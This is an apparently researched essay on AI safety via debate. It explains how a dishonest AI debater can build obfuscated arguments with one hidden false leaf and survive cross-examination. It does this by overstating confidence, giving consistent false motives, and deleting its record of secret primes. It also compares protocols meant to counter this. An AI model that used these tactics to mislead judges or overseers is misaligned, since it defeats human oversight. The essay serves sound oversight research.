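Suppose the dishonest debater wants to defend a false conclusion F. It picks a statement A that both debaters consider 50% likely, and makes two claims:

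- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

Together, (1) and (2) imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of the two statements is false. If A is true, (2) is false because F is false. If A is false, (1) is false, and (2) is true because its first part is false.

When the honest debater disputes one of these, call the disputed claim G. The dishonest debater picks a fresh statement B, again 50% likely, and supports G with B ⇒ G and (B ⇒ G) ⇒ G. These also imply G. There are three cases to check:

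| Case | B ⇒ G | (B ⇒ G) ⇒ G |
|---|---|---|
| G is true | True | True |
| G is false, B is true | False | True |
| G is false, B is false | True | False |

So a true claim has two true subclaims, and a false claim has exactly one false subclaim. After two rounds the argument has four leaves, with a statement B used to defend (1) and a statement C used to defend (2). Which leaf is false depends on the statements that neither debater can settle:

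| A | The other statement | The one false leaf |
|---|---|---|
| False | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| False | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| True | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| True | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

If the statements are independent, each of the four leaves has a 25% chance of being the false one. The same reasoning applies at every further level. The first level has one false claim, and each false claim has exactly one false subclaim, so every level has exactly one false claim. An argument of depth *d* therefore has 2ᵈ leaves, one of them false. Its flaw density is 1 in 1,024 at depth ten and about 1 in a million at depth twenty. No argument with the same number of leaves can have a lower flaw density, because an argument with valid steps and a false conclusion must have at least one false leaf.

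The lower levels use B ⇒ G instead of B alone because, if G were true and B false, claiming B would add a flaw where there was none. B ⇒ G is true whenever G is true, and 50% likely to be true when G is false, as step 2 of the recipe requires.

The 2020 rules let the honest debater express what it knows about the two top claims by conditioning its answers on its opponent's earlier answers. It can assign 50% probability to A, and 0% to A ⇒ F if A is true. But this doesn't help settle the debate, because once the debaters assume A, deciding whether A ⇒ F holds is the same as deciding whether F is true, which was the original question.

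The construction needs a supply of statements that neither debater can settle. "The 10⁴⁰th decimal digit of pi is even" is one, but a judge would be suspicious of a physics argument that relied on it. The logic shows that the flaw density can be as low as the dishonest debater likes, but not that there are always enough undecided statements that are also relevant and natural-sounding, as steps 2 and 3 of the recipe require.

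### A count that is slightly too high

Barnes and colleagues apply the idea to a counting debate like the earlier one about primes up to 20, except that the debaters can count only short ranges exactly. For longer ranges, they have an estimate that is right on average and becomes more accurate as the range gets shorter. They also happen to know the exact total for some long ranges.

For example, suppose a range consists of 1,024 blocks, and the debaters can count exactly only within one block. Both know the total is 50,000, but the dishonest debater claims 50,008. It needs figures for the two halves that add up to its claim. Its estimates are 25,001 and 24,997, which fall short by 10, so it adds 5 to each and claims 25,006 and 25,002. If the true counts are 25,002 and 24,998, each claim is 4 too high.

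The honest debater has the same estimates. Both claims are 5 above its own figures, so neither looks more suspicious than the other, and it has to pick one at random. The dishonest debater then splits that half in the same way, and the average error halves with each round:

| Rounds played | Blocks still in dispute | Average surplus in them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 8 |
| 1 | 512 | 4 |
| 2 | 256 | 2 |
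| 3 | 128 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1/128 |

After three rounds, one surplus item is typically left among 128 blocks, and the honest debater must choose the correct half seven more times. Ten random choices are equally likely to end at any of the 1,024 leaves, 8 of which are false, so the chance of reaching a false one is 8/1,024, or about 0.8%. In the other 99.2% of debates, the judge checks a block, finds that the dishonest debater counted it correctly, and has no reason to doubt the total.

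This method works only for small lies. If the dishonest debater claimed 50,512 and this made the counts wrong in 512 of the blocks, the honest debater would reach a false leaf half the time, even though the total would be only about 1% too high. Poor estimates also make the lie easier to find. If one half came out 20 too high and the other 12 too low, the total would still be 8 too high, but there would be 32 errors to find instead of 8.

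### The Bernoulli principle

An argument doesn't have to be long to defeat both debaters. In one of the OpenAI team's physics debates, which Barnes and colleagues describe, Beth Barnes played both sides. The question was about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was convinced that without friction both must squirt equally far, because otherwise it would be possible to build a perpetual motion machine. An argument for a different answer would have to involve friction or some other loss of energy to be correct. The dishonest side could nevertheless argue as follows:

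1. By the Bernoulli principle, faster-flowing water has a lower pressure, if its height doesn't change.
2. The principle applies when no energy is lost.
3. Higher pressure makes water squirt further.
4. According to the principle, the pressure is higher in one pipe than in the other.
5. Water from that pipe therefore squirts further.

Barnes, who was arguing the honest side, was fairly sure that the argument was wrong but couldn't point to the flaw. If the pipes have open ends, the flaw is probably in step 3. When no energy is lost, water at a lower pressure is already moving faster, which makes up for the pressure difference. A debater who knew this could have won, so the argument was obfuscated only for someone with Barnes's knowledge at the time.

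The honest side might still win by explaining about perpetual motion, which is simpler and more convincing. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on this, because recursion is supposed to spare the judge from weighing whole arguments. They expected such weighing to work less well in subjects the judge doesn't understand.

This is a single debate, and the argument has too few steps to meet the condition about size. A judge who could assess each step would soon find the flaw. But the debate clearly shows the condition about ignorance, because the person who made the dishonest argument couldn't refute it.

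### Trees for ordinary physics problems

Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, they could build an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying. They published argument trees for three of the questions, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node is a question with an honest and a dishonest answer, and the dishonest answers to the questions below it are supposed to imply its own dishonest answer. The team saw no easy way to find the flaw other than checking every node, and at the early branches it was unclear which half contained the flaw.

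The tactic doesn't depend on cryptography or symbolic logic, since the questions in these trees are short puzzles in ordinary language that the debaters understood. The team also saw debaters use the tactic in free-form debates without rounds or trees. It was less clear how much it helped there, because a dishonest debater already had other ways to confuse the judge.

Barnes and Christiano also built honest trees for comparison, and these were not much simpler. Two had around 30 nodes each with less than half of the tree expanded. Another, about icebergs, had more than 20 nodes and had reached a leaf in only one branch. The honest side would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one particular node of that tree. It would have had to restructure that part of the argument to cover gravity and buoyancy in both water and air.

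In the two honest trees with about 30 nodes, the largest disagreement over any leaf was about 100% against 96%. Even disagreements this small can change the conclusion when it depends on many claims. If 17 independent claims are each 96% likely, the chance that all of them are true is just under 50%, and with 30 claims it is 29%. A dishonest debater can therefore accept that each claim is very likely and still reject the conclusion. To side with the honest debater, the judge often needs to be at least 99% confident about a leaf, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

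Small differences in probability also complicate the rewards. Suppose the dishonest debater says a claim is 99.99% likely when the right figure is 98%. If the judge preferred the probability closer to the actual outcome, the dishonest debater would win 98% of the time, so the team changed the scoring to make accurate probabilities earn the most on average. But if only one leaf in a thousand is false, the honest debater gains its advantage only in the rare debates that reach a false leaf.

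Judges could still reject obfuscated arguments if these had some recognisable feature. They can't reject an argument merely because it isn't the reason the debater came to hold its view, since this can be true of an honest debater too. An expert may rely on shortcuts and intuitions that a layperson can't follow, and must either justify these to the judge or lay out the whole argument without them. This is also why honest trees grow so long. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more cases than those in which they could, in a reasonable time, write an equally convincing argument that a layperson could check at every step. Length and complexity don't identify the dishonest side either, since honest arguments are also long and complex.

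An expert might still sense that something is wrong with the argument. In a discussion of the trees, a reader took the finding to be that an expert can generally build a flawed argument that doesn't immediately look suspect and whose flaw an equally competent expert can't find. The reply was that the argument only has to look acceptable to the judge. A physicist who has solved many problems may feel that an approach makes things messy, but that feeling is hard to defend in a debate.

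The same reader noticed that the honest debater in the ball example had spread its doubt evenly over the parts of the argument, as someone would if they knew only that the conclusion was wrong. The reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaw. The team had not tested this systematically, so some of the trees may have been obfuscated only for the people who built them.

### Whether the recipe works for any claim

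In her 2025 comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes said it was "definitely plausible" that her recipe fails for arbitrary claims, given fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know. The recipe needs a new subclaim in every round about which both debaters are undecided. In many subjects, debaters who know something about one subclaim will have some information about the next. As the earlier table shows, an honest debater that is right 90% of the time in each round already catches the flaw in about a third of ten-round debates.

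A reader of *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly argued that an obfuscated argument must spread the probability of error over many leaves, which is easy with prime factors but might often be difficult, and that debaters might be able to tell when it is difficult. The reader suggested trying to build an obfuscated argument about primality testing to see what makes it difficult. A reply in the same discussion described a weaker kind of obfuscation that is probably common. When somebody asks for the best of something, a debater can give the best answer it has found so far while knowing that more work might find a better one. An opponent with more resources can usually win such a debate by doing that work. Factoring is different because partial work on it gives almost no partial knowledge.

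Code seems to lie between these cases. Brown-Cohen and Irving give the example of a programmer who submits all the logic for a task as one giant function. The function is probably full of bugs, but a reviewer can't be sure where they are, and the programmer probably doesn't know either.

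## What an obfuscated argument's author says under cross-examination

Suppose the dishonest debater has built the logical argument for a false conclusion F to a depth of ten. The argument uses 1,023 statements that neither debater can settle and has 1,024 leaves, exactly one of them false. The honest debater knows that F is false. It can put each question to about ten frozen copies of its opponent and quote whichever answer it likes. Barnes and Christiano explained how to construct such an argument but did not question its author. The interrogation below applies the 2020 rules to their construction. Except where a source is credited, it is original analysis and does not record a real debate.

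The author can handle nearly every question by answering as if it sincerely believed both A and F. In the construction, a true claim always has two true subclaims, so if A and F were both true, all 1,024 leaves would be true, whether or not the other 1,022 statements were. Answers given under this policy therefore can't contradict each other, because they would all be true if A and F were. The copies don't need to know which branch the debaters went on to dispute, because the policy is the same on every branch.

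### What does A mean?

Let A be the statement that the 10⁴⁰th decimal digit of pi is even. When the honest debater asks what this means, each copy of the dishonest debater correctly replies that the digit is 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The copies can all give this exact answer because the statement is easy to understand, even though nobody can calculate the digit.

In her 2021 interview with Filan, Barnes said that the team takes a debater's statement to mean whatever the debater would have said it meant immediately after writing it. By that standard the questioning has succeeded, because the argument now has a single meaning. The liar who used "between" in two senses lost after having to choose one, because the honest debater could count the primes and see which claim was false under that meaning. With an obfuscated argument, knowing exactly what A means doesn't help the honest debater find out whether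 A is true.

The 2020 rules make it easier for the author to be precise. A debater can number a piece of text and refer to it by that number later, and the judge can trust that the number stands for the same words. A copy of the debater can therefore answer "A is the statement I numbered (3)" without risking a bad paraphrase.

An honest debater with an equally long argument for a true conclusion would also define its terms, though perhaps less neatly, because it has to use the concepts the subject requires. The dishonest debater can choose subclaims that are easy to define, as long as they are undecided and seem relevant. If the subject requires the concept of "displacement", the honest debater must explain in 200 characters which of several volumes it means, and its ten copies may not all choose the same wording.

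### How do you defend this step?

Here the copies may well differ. Those that answer questions about A are copies of the author just after it wrote A and A ⇒ F, before it chose a statement B to defend A. One copy may use B and another may use some other undecided statement, D. Ten copies could offer ten different defences, which would look like the inconsistent answers that exposed the improvising liar in the lamp example.

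Unlike a lamp, which is either on or off at a given step, a claim can have any number of supports. The first copy's subclaims are B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. The second copy's are the same with D in place of B. All four are true if A is true, so none of them rules out another. This holds even if one copy uses B and another uses its opposite. "If B, then A" and "if not B, then A" can both be true, although they sound like rival claims, and together they prove A.

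The same thing happens with RSA-2048. Ten copies of the debater who denies that it has prime factors might each split the range at a different number, which gives twenty claims of the form "no prime factor below X" or "no prime factor above X". All twenty follow from the denial, so no two of them conflict. The honest debater's copies might also differ without contradicting each other, with one using the Miller-Rabin test to show that the number is composite and another using the simpler Fermat test.

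A liar following the plain-language recipe takes a little more risk, because it asserts its subclaims outright. If one copy supported the answer with C and another with "not C", the honest debater could quote them side by side. This is unlikely, because the recipe requires each subclaim to be probably true if the answer is right, and C and "not C" can't both be probable.

The honest debater might instead ask whether the subclaims support the conclusion. Barnes and Christiano added a rule to handle debaters who make true claims with a misleading overall implication. Each argument includes the extra question of which answer is better given everything the debaters have said in that round, and the opponent can recurse into it. This rule doesn't help here because the argument's only flaw is in one leaf. A and A ⇒ F do imply F, and the subclaims imply the conclusion at every other level too.

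Asking for ten defences gives the honest debater one chance. Each copy improvises, so one of them might choose a subclaim that the honest debater can refute. If each copy independently made this mistake 10% of the time, at least one of the ten would make it 65% of the time. The honest debater could then show the judge a bad defence of A. But people often give bad arguments for true claims, so the author can say that this was one and offer another. The author's copies never agreed on that defence, so there is no commitment to enforce. An honest debater would need the same leniency if one of its ten copies botched a proof.

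### How likely is A?

The author has to lie when asked this question. It considers A 50% likely but says that A is nearly certain. All its copies can tell the same lie, because each knows which side it is defending and needs no other information. The judge can't refute the stated probability by checking A, either, because a debater that called A 99% likely might just have been unlucky if A turned out to be false.

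How much the author lies depends on which level of the argument the honest debater asks about. One of the two claims at the first level is false, so the author's sincere confidence in each is 50%. At the second level one claim in four is false, so its confidence is 75%. This rises to about 97% at the fifth level and 99.9% at the leaves. A copy that claims near-certainty therefore exaggerates by about 50 percentage points at the top and a tenth of a point at the bottom. The large exaggerations are about claims that the judge has no way to assess, while the author is almost sincere about the leaves, which the judge is supposed to be able to check.

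The honest debater could try to use these answers to show that the author's stated confidence is inconsistent. Suppose an argument needs thirty independent steps and the copies call each of them 98% likely. The chance that all thirty are correct is then only about 55%. If the author also claimed to be 95% sure of its conclusion, the judge could find the conflict by multiplying the probabilities. To avoid it, the copies would have to call each step about 99.8% likely, which overstates their real confidence by nearly two points.

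This trap works on a debater that is honest about its steps but overconfident in its conclusion. It weakens as the argument gains leaves, because the same total exaggeration is spread over more of them. The table shows how much an author must overstate its confidence in each leaf to claim 95% confidence in the conclusion, if one leaf is false and the judge multiplies these confidences as though the leaves were independent.

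| Leaves, one of them false | Sincere confidence in each leaf | Confidence the author must claim | Overstatement, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 96.9% | 99.84% | 3.0 |
| 128 | 99.2% | 99.96% | 0.7 |
| 1,024 | 99.90% | 99.995% | 0.09 |
| 1,048,576 | 99.99990% | 99.999995% | 0.00009 |

In an argument with 1,024 leaves, overstating each leaf's probability by a tenth of a percentage point is enough to make a false conclusion look nearly certain. No judge can tell by reading a claim whether it deserves 99.90% or 99.995% confidence. Barnes and Christiano doubted that judges could be even 99% confident about the leaves of their honest trees.

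Checking leaves at random helps only if the judge checks many of them. A judge who checks 100 of the 1,024 leaves has a 10% chance of finding the false one, and a 95% chance takes 973 leaves. Barnes and Christiano point out that anyone who can check that many doesn't need a complicated debate. Both debaters could instead write out their entire arguments, and a model trained to imitate a human judge could look for flaws. This is realistic for 1,024 leaves but not for an argument forty levels deep, which has about a trillion leaves.

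A cleverer protocol can't avoid this problem if it only collects people's verdicts and can't look into how they reach them. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves that any protocol with this "black-box" access needs at least on the order of ρᵈ verdicts to find a flawed subclaim with a reasonable chance, where *d* is the depth of the argument and ρ measures how sensitive a step's conclusion is to errors in its subclaims. If ρ is 2 for a step that fails when either of its two subclaims fails, an argument with ten levels requires about 2¹⁰ verdicts, or one for every leaf.

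Scoring the debaters' probabilities penalizes the exaggeration, but very rarely. Barnes and Christiano's rule scores a debate by how much evidence the outcome provides for one debater's figures over the other's. Suppose every debate ends at a random leaf that the judge can check, and the honest debater gives a 99.90% probability that the leaf is true while the author gives 99.995%. In natural logarithms, the honest debater gains 2.97 in the one debate out of 1,024 that reaches the false leaf. It loses a total of 0.95 over the other 1,023, because the author's figure was slightly closer to the truth in each of them. The honest debater therefore scores better on average, so a long enough training run could in principle reward honesty, even though the author scores better in almost every debate.

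The arithmetic trap is harder on an honest debater who answers candidly. If it is 99.9% sure of each of 1,024 true steps, the judge multiplies and gets about 36% for the conclusion. Mathematicians face the same problem when they trust a long proof more than multiplying their confidence in each line would allow. The honest debater can avoid the trap by exaggerating, as the liar does, or by explaining that the steps are not independent, so the judge can't simply multiply. The liar's steps are not independent either, and multiplying its sincere figures gives 37%, although it knows the conclusion is false.

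### Which step do you trust least?

The argument's author considers all 1,024 leaves equally likely to be the false one, so when the honest debater asks which one it is, the author sincerely answers "I don't know." Ten copies of the author will all give the same sincere answer.

If the judge insists that the author name a leaf, copies of the author that choose at random will name different ones. Their answers don't contradict each other, because a person with no least favourite among 1,024 things may also name a different one each time. The answers don't help the honest debater much either, since ten random picks include the false leaf only about 1% of the time. The author can also have all its copies follow a simple rule, such as naming the first leaf. An honest debater who disputes that leaf will almost always waste the debate on a true claim, because only one of the 1,024 leaves is false.

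The honest debater can ask more pointedly where the mistake would be if the conclusion were wrong. The sincere answer is that it is equally likely to be in either half of the argument. The dishonest debater has little reason to hide this, because the honest debater already knows it. Barnes and colleagues assume that the debaters are copies of one model and that each knows everything the other knows. Under that assumption, questioning commits the dishonest debater to its answers but can't reveal a suspicion that the honest debater doesn't share.

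An honest debater with a long true argument would also say that it doesn't know, since it would have repaired any step it knew to be weak. Being more forthcoming may even hurt it, because if it names the step it finds hardest to explain, the opponent will take the debate there, and the judge may well be less than 99% convinced. A dishonest debater that names an arbitrary leaf reveals no such weak point.

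The rule that penalizes debaters for choosing a branch has a similar effect. Barnes told Filan that it should hurt a dishonest debater, who keeps taking penalties to attack an honest argument and never finds the mistake that would win them back. But an honest debater who attacks the 1,024-leaf argument also takes a penalty at each level, and in 1,023 debates out of 1,024 it reaches a true leaf and has no mistake to show the judge.

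### How did you come to choose A?

The author chose A because it wanted a statement that sounded relevant and that neither debater could settle. When asked why they chose A, its copies will say that it seemed the natural way to break the problem down. They can all give this answer because the question is about motives, and the judge has no independent record of those. If the two debaters share activations (the intermediate results inside the network), as Barnes assumed when she explained cross-examination to Filan, the honest debater may know the real motive. It can report the motive, but the author will deny it, and the judge will have only their conflicting accounts.

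Even if the honest debater proved that the author chose A for a bad reason, A could still be true. The flaw is just as likely to be in A ⇒ F, and knowing why the author chose A doesn't help the judge find it.

An honest debater can find this question more awkward than a liar does, because its argument doesn't have to follow the reasoning that led to its belief. Barnes gave Filan an example from physics. A debater may have learned from many problems that an approach based on conservation of energy is more likely to give the right answer than one based on forces, without having any logical argument for this. If it then works out a step-by-step argument for the judge, it would honestly have to say that it already believed the conclusion and wrote the argument afterwards. A liar could also truthfully say that it wrote the argument afterwards, so the honest answer doesn't help the judge tell them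 apart.

The questioner might then ask how the honest debater knows that the energy approach works better. The opponent can reply that in its experience forces have worked better. In principle, the debaters could settle this by recursion. One would state how well the approach did on each half of the examples it had learned from, and the other would dispute one of the halves. But Barnes expects a reasonably efficient model to have discarded that information and kept only the lesson. Its copies would agree that the approach works but have no evidence for it, much like the liar's copies when asked about A.

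An expert might still recognise an unnatural choice of A. Barnes said that an odd argument about mechanics might strike her as "a bit fishy", but that in quantum physics she would have no idea which strategies were reasonable. The origin question is therefore least useful when the judge doesn't know the subject, which is when people want debate.

### Two consistent witnesses

After all five questions, both debaters have defined their terms and offered more than one defence of their steps. Both are confident in every step, can't name a weak one, and have an ordinary story about where their argument came from. Each also insists that the other's argument must be wrong somewhere but can't say where.

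The construction makes it possible to say how little separates the two. From its second level down, it supports every claim G with B ⇒ G and (B ⇒ G) ⇒ G. Suppose that both debaters use this pattern from the top, the honest one for a true conclusion and the dishonest one for a false conclusion. The honest argument then has no false leaves, whichever undecided statements it uses, and the dishonest argument has one. The pattern and the number of leaves are the same. (A real honest debater would have better reasons to offer than this pattern, which would serve any conclusion equally well, but the judge may be unable to recognise them as better.)

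If a judge starts out undecided between the two arguments, then checks one random leaf of one argument and finds it true, the probability that this is the honest argument rises from 50% to 50.02%. After 100 different leaves, all true, it is still only 52.6%.

The judge is instructed to rule against a proven liar, but this doesn't settle the matter because the argument's author has lied about its confidence and motives without leaving evidence of either lie. The judge could call a draw, but that would be good enough for the dishonest debater. Barnes told Filan that the team was as worried about dishonest debaters who could force a draw as about those who could win, because a method that always ends in a draw is unusable.

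The honest debater could still try to break the tie by asking whether its opponent could find a flaw in the honest argument if there were one. The dishonest debater says no. This may be false, but its copies can all give the same answer. When the dishonest debater asks the same question about its own argument, the honest debater truthfully says no. The judge has to decide from the arguments themselves which debater to believe.

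In the discussion of Barnes and Christiano's work, a reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether its opponent's argument was obfuscated. But the dishonest debater can make the same accusation about the honest argument, so the judge needs something other than the debaters' consistency to choose between them.

Without a way to tell obfuscated arguments from sound ones, a judge can only accept both or reject both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose to reject both in prover-estimator debate, a protocol designed to avoid obfuscation. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator, rather than the prover, assigns a probability to each. The prover must then show that one of these probabilities is wrong in a particular direction. If neither debater can locate a flaw, the estimator wins. The estimator can give low probabilities to the subclaims of an obfuscated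 argument, and the prover, who doesn't know which ones are true, can't reliably identify an unreasonable probability.

An honest prover can therefore win only with what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its subclaims. The 1,024-leaf argument is unstable because lowering each leaf's probability from near-certainty by a tenth of a percentage point cuts the product to a little over a third. The protocol would also reject an equally unstable argument that was true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this is necessary because the protocol can't distinguish true from false arguments of this kind, and they consider it reasonable to distrust a conclusion that depends very precisely on many imprecise human judgments. An honest prover needs only one stable way of breaking down its problem, but for some true answers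 every breakdown it could find efficiently may be unstable, and it then loses despite being right.

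## Whether the liar's ignorance or the questioner's defeats cross-examination

The dishonest debater that wrote the 1,024-leaf argument survives questioning without knowing where its argument breaks. This does not by itself show that cross-examination helps only if the liar knows where the flaw is.

The best case for this claim is that questions can bring out only what a witness already has in mind. Questioning exposes a lie by bringing it into conflict with something the liar knows, as when a suspect mentions a detail that only someone at the scene could have seen. A debater that doesn't know which step is false has no such knowledge to hide. Its "I don't know" is sincere, all its copies will give the same answer, and rewording the question can't get the flaw's location out of them.

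All of this is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the honest debater doesn't need the liar to tell it where the flaw is. It may be able to find the flaw itself once it knows exactly what the argument says, and copies of the liar can tell it that even if they don't know where the flaw is.

The researchers who described the problem did not blame the liar's ignorance alone. Barnes and Christiano and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* both define an obfuscated argument by conditions on both debaters. Barnes and colleagues and Shah and colleagues attribute the dishonest debater's success to its opponent's inability to tell which part is flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a dishonest debater that quickly produces an argument its opponent would need exponential time to refute, but they don't say what the dishonest debater knows. Barnes came closest to blaming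 the liar's ignorance when she told Filan that debate relies on "the debaters' knowledge of where the mistake is", but she was speaking of both debaters.

### Four kinds of knowledge

A debater can know that its conclusion is false, what its argument says, where the flaw is, and how it made the argument. These come apart in the following examples:

| Debater defending a false answer | Conclusion is false | What the argument says | Where the flaw is | How it made the argument |
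|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invents the state of each lamp when asked | Knows | Doesn't know | Doesn't know | Knows |
| Builds the 1,024-leaf argument | Knows | Knows | Doesn't know | Knows |
| Counts 9 as a prime by mistake | Doesn't know | Knows | Doesn't know | Knows, apart from the mistake |
| Plants a flaw on purpose | Knows | Knows | Knows | Knows |

The debater that made the 1,024-leaf argument knows how it made it, but its method makes every leaf equally likely to contain the flaw. Knowing how an argument was made therefore reveals the flaw only if the debater chose where to put it.

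In AI debate, the honest debater needs to find a flaw in only one of its opponent's arguments, so a single line of dispute can stand for a whole tree of arguments. Irving and colleagues contrast this with competitive debating, where a team loses marks for leaving any of its opponent's arguments unanswered. They caution that when an argument combines several pieces of weak evidence, refuting one piece may not refute the whole.

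Through cross-examination, the honest debater learns directly what the argument says. The liar's copies reveal where the flaw is only if the liar knows and lets it slip. Otherwise the honest debater has to work out where the flaw is.

### Four debates

There are four cases, depending on whether the liar knows the flaw in its argument and whether the questioner can find it. Questioning "helps" if it makes the honest debater more likely to show the judge a flaw than open debate does.

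| | Questioner can find the flaw once the meaning is fixed | Questioner can't find the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **Liar knows where the flaw is** | "Between 5 and 10": questioning helps | Two secret primes: questioning fails unless a copy gives the secret away |
| **Liar doesn't know** | Bernoulli argument against a better physicist: questioning helps | 1,024-leaf argument: questioning fails |

The debater that claimed there were two primes "between 5 and 10" could count them and knew that either reading of "between" left a flaw in its argument. But a debater that couldn't tell primes from other numbers would also have lost to the same question, because the honest debater could check the numbers itself.

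The Bernoulli argument illustrates how a stronger questioner can cross-examine a liar who doesn't know where the flaw is. When Barnes played both sides, neither side could find it. Suppose instead that a better physicist plays the honest side and suspects the step "higher pressure makes water squirt further". The physicist asks copies of the opponent whether this step compares water moving at the same speed. If they say yes, the physicist disputes the inference, because the step is true but doesn't support the conclusion when the argument got its difference in pressure from a difference in speed. If they say no, the physicist disputes the step itself, because slower water at higher pressure need not squirt further. The copies can clarify what the step means without knowing that it is the problem.

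This result goes against the claim that the liar must know the flaw in its argument. It also shows that questioning makes only a limited contribution. If the dishonest debater had written "at the same speed" in its argument, the physicist could have disputed the inference at once, without needing copies.

The four cases cover arguments with settled content, or with an ambiguity that a few questions can resolve. A debater that improvises, like the one with no settled lamp rows, will contradict itself even if neither side can find a flaw. To avoid contradicting itself, a liar needs to know its argument's content, but not where the flaw is.

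### Two secret primes

A liar that knows where its argument fails can still survive questioning. For example, a debater could privately multiply two random 300-digit primes and claim that the product N is prime. A computer can find such primes quickly, since about one in 345 odd numbers of that size is prime and each candidate takes little time to test. The debater then supports its claim as in the RSA-2048 debate, by saying that N has no prime factor below some X and none between X and N. Unlike the debater in that example, it knows the factors, so it knows which of these claims is false.

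The honest debater can run a primality test and learn that N is composite, but it can't find the factors. There are more than 10²⁹⁷ primes of 300 digits, too many to try, and no known method of factoring a 600-digit number of this kind is practical on today's computers. So it questions copies of its opponent, frozen after the opponent multiplied two primes to get N. The copies all know the two primes but answer as if N were prime. Asked for the smallest factor above 1, they say "N", and asked whether any such factor is below X, they say "no". Their answers agree because each copy can work them out from the claim that N is prime.

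Questions about how the liar found N are more dangerous for it. One copy might say that it tried random numbers until one passed a test, and another that it remembered N from a list. These stories can't both be true, whereas two different defences of the same claim could be. The liar therefore has to settle on one story before its opponent freezes the copies, which it can do with a short private note.

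As with RSA-2048, the honest debater may persuade the judge by explaining the primality test. Its own argument would then have succeeded, and the questioning would have contributed nothing.

The liar's knowledge does matter in one way, because only a debater that knows a secret can reveal it by accident. If each of ten copies reveals one of the primes 1% of the time, at least one copy does so in 9.6% of debates. If the rate is 0.1%, this happens in 1% of debates. One slip settles the debate, because the judge can divide N by the number and see that it is a factor. The debater that wrote the 1,024-leaf argument can't make this mistake, because it doesn't know where its flaw is. A careful liar would therefore delete its record of the two primes before making its claim, since the copies need only N. A liar that reliably keeps secrets doesn't need this protection.

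Inspecting the copies might work better than questioning them. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* describes a form of debate in which each debater has transparency tools for examining what happens inside the other's network. The debaters can apply these tools to frozen copies from any earlier point, and the rules reward them for exposing deception. With good enough tools, the honest debater could read the two primes directly. It could not read the location of a flaw in the 1,024-leaf argument, because no copy contains it, but it might find that the debater who wrote the argument privately considers A 50% likely while calling it nearly certain. That would prove the lie about confidence, which questioning could not do. However, the tools would have to reliably detect what a model believes, which is much more than the rules of cross-examination require.

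### When both debaters know the same things

The 2020 assumption is that the debaters, as copies of one model, know the same things. The cases of the better physicist and the secret primes don't fit it. If the assumption holds, either both debaters can find the flaw or neither can, so for an argument with settled content it makes no difference whether we attribute the failure of cross-examination to the liar's ignorance or the questioner's.

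Suppose an argument has fixed content, *n* leaves of which *k* are false, and otherwise valid steps. A debater guessing at random would name a false leaf with probability *δ* = *k*/*n*, the flaw density, so a debater must clearly beat *δ* to count as knowing where the flaw is. Let *q* be the questioner's best chance of naming a false leaf after asking the liar's copies *m* questions, and let *ℓ* be the liar's best chance of naming one.

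1. Suppose the liar knows everything the questioner knows. The liar can then play both parts in private: it chooses the questions the questioner would ask, answers them as its copies would, and names the leaf the questioner would name. So *ℓ* is at least *q*, provided the liar's computing budget covers the questioner's work and the *m* answers.
2. Suppose the questioner knows everything the liar knows and has at least as large a budget. It can search for the flaw in the way the liar would. So *q* is at least *ℓ*, even if the questioner asks nothing.

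Under the first condition, questioning can locate the flaw *only if* the liar could have located it, and under the second, the questioner can locate it *if* the liar can. The claim about the liar's knowledge depends on both conditions.

The liar's knowledge is neither sufficient nor necessary for cross-examination to work. With the secret primes, cross-examination fails because *q* is barely above zero, even though *ℓ* is 1. It works with the better physicist, where *ℓ* is no better than a guess but *q* is close to 1.

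The budget in the first condition is usually small. Ten copies in each of thirty rounds give 300 answers, which total at most 60,000 characters under the 2020 rules. A liar that could find the flaw by questioning itself at this length already had the knowledge it needed but hadn't yet looked for the flaw.

An honest debater that has located the flaw can win only if it can take the dispute there and the judge can assess the leaf. Questioning still helps an honest debater that knows the location in advance, because it stops the liar from changing what the leaf means.

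### When the assumption fails

Copies of one model start with the same knowledge, but they can acquire different knowledge during a debate. The debater with the secret primes might have the same weights as its opponent, but it has also done a private calculation with random numbers. If the debaters share activations, as Barnes assumed, the opponent can see that calculation. That assumption fails if the developers give each debater private space to reason in.

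The debaters may also have unequal time. A liar can spend hours preparing an argument that its opponent has to answer in minutes. Even two copies with the same weights would then differ in what they could find in the time they had.

Human debaters never satisfied the assumption. The OpenAI team's replay rule only approximated it, by relying on the two debaters to tell each other honestly how they would answer.

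Developers can also use different models for the two sides. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports experiments with five pairings, in which one model answered code and logic problems with program-checkable answers and another criticised its answers. Debate helped the judge significantly more than a single advocate did in the three pairings where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. It had no effect in the other two. This is only indirect evidence that the challenger's ability matters, because the critic didn't question copies of the proposer and the comparison that mattered was between the critic and the judge. The experiments don't show whether it matters that the proposer knows its own mistake.

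### What unlimited computing power assumes

The theoretical results in favour of cross-examination avoid the problem of ignorance by assuming that debaters have unlimited computing power. These results use three classes of problem.

PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory but unlimited time. One such problem is finding the winner of a board game with a limited number of moves. A computer can explore one line of play, erase it and reuse the memory for the next, so it needs little memory even if there are a huge number of lines. An ordinary debate resembles one line of play.

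In NEXP, even the solution to a problem may be exponentially long. For example, a short program can describe a map with 2¹⁰⁰ regions by reporting whether two given regions share a border. The problem is to decide whether the map can be coloured with three colours so that no neighbours match. A solution would list 2¹⁰⁰ colours, far too many to write down.

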